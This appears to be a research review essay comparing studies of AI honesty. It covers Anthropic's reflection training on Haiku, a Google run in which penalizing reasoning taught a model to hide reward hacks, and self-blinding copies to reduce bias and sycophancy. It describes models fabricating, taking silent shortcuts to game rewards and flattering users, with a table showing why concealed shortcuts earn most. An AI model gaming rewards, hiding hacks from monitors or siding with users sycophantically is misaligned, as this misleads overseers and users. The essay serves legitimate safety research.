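Training cut the average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on the fabrication benchmark and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the deception benchmark. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in Haiku's J-space as it read the test prompts, before it wrote anything. The researchers selected the ethics and reflection words that gained the most prominence, 176 for the fabrication benchmark and 63 for the deception benchmark, and ablated their directions in both versions of the model.

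| Average score (lower is more honest) | Before reflection training | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabrication, concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deception | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deception, concepts removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

These results are good evidence that what Haiku says about honesty and how honestly it behaves have a shared cause. Haiku didn't write a reflection during the tests, so it can't have become more honest by reading one. On the fabrication benchmark, the improvement depended almost entirely on internal representations of the words a reflection would have used. The same representations apparently make Haiku more likely to talk about honesty when asked and to be honest unprompted.

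In the deception experiment, removing the concepts raised the trained model's score by 0.18, more than half of the original improvement, but it also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10. With the concepts removed from both versions, the trained model still did better by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before. By this comparison, the chosen concepts account for only about a quarter of the improvement, so the result is weaker than it looks from the trained model alone. Some of the rest may come from concepts that weren't on the list. The ablation may also have been incomplete, since Neel Nanda cautions in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that removing lens vectors removes only part of a concept.

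Both benchmarks also measure what Haiku said, so neither shows that it would fake fewer bugs. In the fabrication transcripts, the agent had already faked the bug, and the test was whether Haiku would admit it. A request for a progress summary is similar to a request to reflect, so part of the improvement could be a trained answer carrying over to a similar question. The role-plays are less like the training examples, which makes them better evidence that the improvement goes beyond this.

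Every test case also contained something to disclose, so a model that had become too quick to confess, or too suspicious of its instructions, would have scored just as well.

### Whether any ethical text would do

Haiku might have improved after training on any text about ethics. The researchers' account of the experiment doesn't include a comparison with such training. The ablation can't rule this out either, because essays on honesty might have put the same concepts into the J-space.

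The scores fit this explanation fairly well. They fell by 87% on the short role-plays and by 72% on the long agent transcripts. The training examples were interrupted agent tasks, so a change tied to those situations should have lowered the score most on the transcripts. The larger drop on the role-plays looks more like a general shift towards honesty, although the two scoring scales differ too much for the comparison to be strong evidence.

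A direct test would attach each reflection to the wrong task. If Haiku improved just as much, the match between reflection and task wouldn't matter. Another test could replace the reflections with comments on something unrelated to ethics, such as programming style, to check whether the content of the reflections matters at all.

If ethical essays worked equally well, the argument for interrupting tasks would fail, but most of the argument for a shared cause would remain. Haiku would still have behaved more honestly after learning to write about honesty, even when it wasn't writing about it. The ablation would still show that this change depended partly on concepts Haiku could put into words.

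### A penalty on written reasoning

Training on a model's words can also make what it writes differ from what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

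Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage of the report about a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other one. The passage doesn't give the number of hacks in the comparison run, so the 26% rise may have happened even without the penalty, since models often learn more hacks during training.

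The number of openly discussed hacks probably fell by much less than 61%. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent and 89 open. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features of its solutions suggest, it ended with 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 open. Open hacks would then have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. This calculation is rough because the features that indicate hacking aren't a direct count of hacks. The 61% figure may also reflect the model using fewer incriminating words for each hack, or dropping those words from reasoning that involved no hack.

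The result resembles Anthropic's earlier experiment with hints, in which models learned to exploit a hint almost every time but rarely mentioned it. Anthropic didn't penalize the models for mentioning the hint, whereas the penalty in Google's run apparently taught the model to leave out something it had previously written.

### Why the two kinds of training differ

Even if the same internal state causes a model's report and its decision, training that changes the report may not change the decision. The training could change the state, which would affect both, or change only how the state produces the report. Which of these happens depends on what the training rewards.

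An invented example shows why a penalty on reasoning favours the second kind of change. Suppose a shortcut always earns one point, while an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, earning 0.4 points on average. The model loses 0.5 points whenever it mentions the shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
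| Takes the shortcut silently | 1.0 |

The model gets the most reward by taking the shortcut silently. Taking it openly still gets more reward than an honest attempt, so the penalty gives the model no reason to stop. A larger penalty would make open shortcuts less rewarding than honest attempts, but silent shortcuts would still get the most reward. Google's actual rewards were surely more complicated, but any penalty that depends on the model mentioning the shortcut has this weakness.

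Reflection training didn't create this conflict. The training didn't score the task itself, so Haiku lost nothing by being honest during the task. Haiku had to write a detailed reflection that fit the situation, which would have been easier if it had already registered what was dishonest about that situation. By contrast, a model that leaves something out only needs to suppress it before writing, as Qwen did when its internal signal of an injected concept faded just before it denied the injection.

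Suppression may be easier for some models than for others. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. He adds that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's. The run with the accidental penalty used a different model, so this is at most part of the explanation.

The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Google counted the shortcuts a model took, while Anthropic scored how honestly Haiku spoke about a fabrication or a hidden instruction. A follow-up experiment could test whether Haiku takes fewer shortcuts after reflection training, and whether any reduction lasts if later training rewards shortcuts again. Without such a test, Anthropic's result gives little reason to expect that reflection training would have prevented the shortcuts in Google's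 run.

Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures support that policy. The model's reasoning was less useful for catching its hacks after the penalty, though it was still useful because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of them.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know

A developer can supply a report when a model makes a decision, instead of hoping the report will influence the decision. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) did this for decisions that should ignore certain facts, such as a loan applicant's race.

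The researchers first tested whether models could ignore a person's race and gender unaided. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 answered yes or no in 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each scenario came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and in a blind version that mentioned neither. The researchers measured how far the log-odds of "yes" in each version were from those in the blind version. On this scale, a difference of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%.

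| What the model had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Avoid discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version, after seeing the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from what the models would have said without knowing the person's race and gender. The worst instruction asked for a kind of self-report, namely what the model would have decided without that knowledge. The models evidently couldn't work this out by imagining it.

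Software can run a second copy of a model on a prompt that omits details such as race and gender, so the model doesn't have to imagine how it would respond without them. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and returned the reply. The models seldom used it. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it. Their prompts to the copy also leaked information. Under the instruction to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either one outright, but a third of its prompts still contained gendered pronouns.

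The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model its copy's answer. Both models mostly adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blind answers than under any other method, and the bias for or against particular groups was no longer statistically significant. The instructions were the same with and without the copy's answer, so the copy's answer affected the decision.

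This may be weak evidence that a model trusts its own judgment in particular, because models also adopted nearly all the wrong logic-puzzle solutions that Kawada and Kellis offered them. Researchers could test whether the source matters by telling the model that the copy's answer came from another model. The source may not matter for reducing bias, as long as the answer comes from a run without the biasing facts.

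### When the model overrides its copy

The models resisted their copies more often when the user had a stake in the answer. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, described each from both sides, and made the model pick a side. They changed only the labels on the two accounts, so that each party was the user in half of the prompts.

Both models favoured the user. Switching which party was the user shifted support for a given position by 16.1 log-odds units in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic overcorrected this bias, leaving it biased against the user by 5.9 units.

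The researchers gave the copy labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" in place of "my side" and "their side". GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 79% of the time and overrode it the rest of the time. The paper gives 85% as Qwen's overall rate of following its copy, but it also gives rates of 94% when the verdict favoured the user and 89% when it didn't, which can't average to 85%. Qwen's override rate is therefore somewhere between 6% and 15%. Both models became much less sycophantic, but a significant bias towards the user remained.

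GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they sided with the user despite having seen an unbiased answer. The evidence for "knowingly" is weak. GPT-4.1 also rejected 17% of the verdicts in the user's favour, so favouritism can explain only the 7-percentage-point gap between the two rates. And a model can act on a bias without recognizing it. The original prompt still shows which side is the user's, and that information can affect the choice directly, although the copy's verdict affects it more.

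The overrides are at least easy to see, since anyone can read the prompt sent to the copy, the copy's reply and the final decision. A biased reasoning trace, by contrast, may never mention the bias. Christian and Mazor expect this advantage to last as models improve. A more capable model may need less written reasoning for a given problem, but the self it would have to simulate also becomes more complex.

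Christian and Mazor suggest another version in which the model redacts its own conversation and the blinded copy carries on from there. The original model would then have no chance to override the copy. But the model would lose the withheld facts for the rest of the conversation, and they acknowledge that a fair decision sometimes depends on them.
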